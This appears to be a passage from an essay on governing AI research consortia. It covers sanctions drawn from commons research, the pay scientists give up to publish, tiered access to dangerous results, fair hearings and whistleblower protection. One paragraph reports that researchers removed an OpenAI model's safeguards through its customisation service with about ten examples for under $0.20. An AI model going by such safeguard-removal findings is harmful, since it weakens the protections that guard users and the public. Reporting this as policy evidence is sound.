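*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found good support for the principles overall. The evidence on graduated sanctions is more mixed. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) reports a laboratory test in which graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term, but there was only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when the group chooses them.

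Historical records give less support for sanctions. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, studied the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, England and Spain that each lasted at least 180 years. Commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions, and they reserved graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Penalties cost money to design and apply, especially if an offender ends up in court.

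Informal penalties, such as a neighbour's reproach, left no trace in the archives the study used. Every common in the sample also survived for a long time, so the researchers could not compare lasting commons with ones that collapsed early. Still, their findings are a good reason not to assume that a consortium with few formal penalties is badly run.

A pasture can recover from slight overgrazing, but a group can't take back a model's weights after a leak. So a small first penalty suits a late notice or a missed meeting, but not a deliberate leak. A large company can also leave a consortium and use its own computers, while villagers can't easily move to another forest.

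The parallel with a fishery is closest for credit. Only one member can announce a discovery first, so an early announcement takes credit from the others, much as an extra catch leaves them fewer fish. Announcements are also easy to monitor because they are public. If a company hides independent work, a consortium would need inspections or informants to detect it before penalties of any size could help.

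### What scientists give up in order to publish

The fall in V from 15 to 11 was hypothetical, but economists have tried to measure what publishing is worth to scientists. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists who were finishing their postdoctoral training and had several job offers, and compared the offers each one had received. Comparing the salaries of different people would have been misleading, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom.

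Stern found that jobs giving biologists more scope for science, such as permission to publish, tended to pay less, even when the comparison included only jobs outside universities. The pattern appeared only when Stern compared offers to the same person, which suggests that differences in ability otherwise hid it. In a working-paper version, Stern estimated the difference at about 25%. At that rate, a biologist with a $100,000 offer from a secretive company might get about $75,000 from one that let her publish.

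Scientists can differ widely in how much they value being able to publish. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies with different publication policies. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, others would give it up for no extra pay, and a few seemed to regard writing papers as a burden. The more able scientists asked for a larger premium.

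According to *The Price of Silence*, scientists who valued papers mainly as a way to get jobs wanted a smaller premium than those who wanted to advance knowledge. A consortium could probably satisfy much of the first group with higher pay, a dated record of their discoveries or a detailed reference. These would do little for scientists who want other researchers to use their results.

Both studies concern biologists, and the survey asked about hypothetical jobs, so the 25% may not hold for AI researchers and is not a measure of V. The selection effect is more useful. A secretive consortium may look stable because the people who mind secrecy never joined or have already left. If abler scientists are more likely to stay away or leave, the consortium's research would get worse even if every member followed the rules.

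### Tiered access and its critics

Tiered access may damage trust less than general secrecy because it restricts only some of the material. It can also reduce the gain from a leak. Suppose a member with full access would gain 10 by selling what it knew. If the group withholds its most dangerous results from that member, the gain might fall to 5 and V from 15 to 11. If the group detects half of all leaks, the expected loss from leaking falls from 7.5 to 5.5. The member would come out ahead by leaking before the restriction, because 10 is more than 7.5, but not after it, because 5 is less than 5.5. The restriction would not discourage a member from announcing its own results early, because it already has them.

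Supporters also argue that a working method for attacking hospital networks could harm many people outside the group who had no say in whether it was published. If the group restricts the method, researchers in the upper tier can still study it and build defences.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may move risky activity out of sight. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, he expects some to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weaker rules. In December 2025, for example, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

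These figures show that some people get round restrictions, but not how many others gave up, so they can't show whether restriction reduces misuse overall.

Gomes also points out that closed models can lose their safeguards. Researchers removed an OpenAI model's safeguards through the company's own customisation service, with as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. This weakens the claim that keeping weights private is enough. But a company that runs such a service can screen the examples and close a customer's account, neither of which is possible once someone has downloaded the model.

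His argument about power is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the processors needed for AI. The United States and China together have 49 regions with these processors, and the rest of the world has 52. A university in a country with no such region can adapt a small open model on its own machines, but without an open model it depends on a foreign company that can raise prices, change the terms or end the service.

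Restriction also leaves fewer people to find mistakes. Suppose each qualified reader has a 2% chance of noticing an error in a safety test. Ten readers would have about an 18% chance of finding it, and 100 readers about an 87% chance. This assumes that readers work independently, so it probably overstates the chance for ten colleagues with the same training and employer. Errors in safety tests could therefore last longest in the upper tier, where they would do the most damage.

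Gomes compares three systems. The first restricts access and offers nothing in its place. The second gives people supervised access, for instance through a monitored and subsidised cloud service. The third, which he prefers, lets weights circulate widely and uses the chips themselves to help verify what people run on them. It would require hardware that most users don't have, and it wouldn't cover older chips. The second system, a form of tiered access, is more practical for a consortium that has to decide now.

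Members of the upper tier may benefit from keeping others out, so at least some of the people who assign tiers should have no commercial interest in the result. Each restriction should have a recorded reason and expire on a set date unless it is renewed. Outside researchers with upper-tier access should also be free to publicly dispute a safety claim without disclosing the method behind it.

### Fair procedure

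Ostrom's principles include quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and the compliance condition suggests one reason. Suppose the group sometimes expels innocent members, with probability e. A member that complies now keeps V with probability 1 − e, so obeying the rules is worth less than before. The condition becomes:

g < (p − e)V

With g = 10, V = 15 and p = 0.8, the company complies if the group makes no mistakes (e = 0). If e is 0.15, the right-hand side falls to 9.75 and the company does not comply. An appeal could reduce e to 0.05, but it might also let a few guilty members escape, lowering p to 0.75. The right-hand side would then be 10.5, and the company would comply again. A group can therefore gain more by avoiding wrongful expulsions than it loses by letting a few offenders go.

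The group should first tell the accused member which rule it may have broken, what the evidence is and what penalty is possible, then allow a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, for a reply. If a leak may be continuing, the group could cut off the member's access to sensitive material at once and hold the hearing within a week. That suspension should end automatically if no hearing takes place.

At the hearing, the accused member needs to see the evidence and answer it. If some of it is too dangerous to show, a vetted adviser could examine it on the member's behalf. Neither the accused nor the accuser should vote. In a group of three, that would leave only one voter, so such a group should appoint an outside arbitrator in advance. MLCommons, by contrast, lets the accused vote and relies on competitors to balance each other.

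Appeals should go to people who took no part in the original decision, preferably outsiders, because members may want to please a powerful partner or get rid of a rival. Publishing short reasons for decisions, without names if necessary, would show other members how the consortium interprets its rules and that it applies them. In Ostrom's account, a small first penalty is useful largely because it shows members that the rules are applied.

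People who report dangers need separate protection. An engineer may discover that a joint model can do something that was ruled out in its safety report, and her confidentiality agreement may forbid her to tell anyone outside the group. If she risks expulsion or dismissal, she may keep quiet, and the group loses one of its cheapest forms of monitoring.

The agreement could let a researcher who is concerned about a danger report it to a named person who works for none of the members, with a deadline for an answer. If no answer comes or the danger is urgent, she could go to a public authority. As a last resort, she could tell the public, giving only as much detail as people need to protect themselves. Her protection should depend on whether she had reasonable grounds for concern, because people who must be certain will often report too late.

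Some members would misuse this protection. A company might describe a rival's embarrassing test result as a danger in order to publish it early, so the protection should not cover claims that a member knows to be false or technical details that weren't needed for the warning. Because a consortium doesn't employ its members' engineers, it can't stop a company from dismissing one. It can make retaliation a breach of the consortium agreement, with the same notice, hearing and penalties as any other breach.
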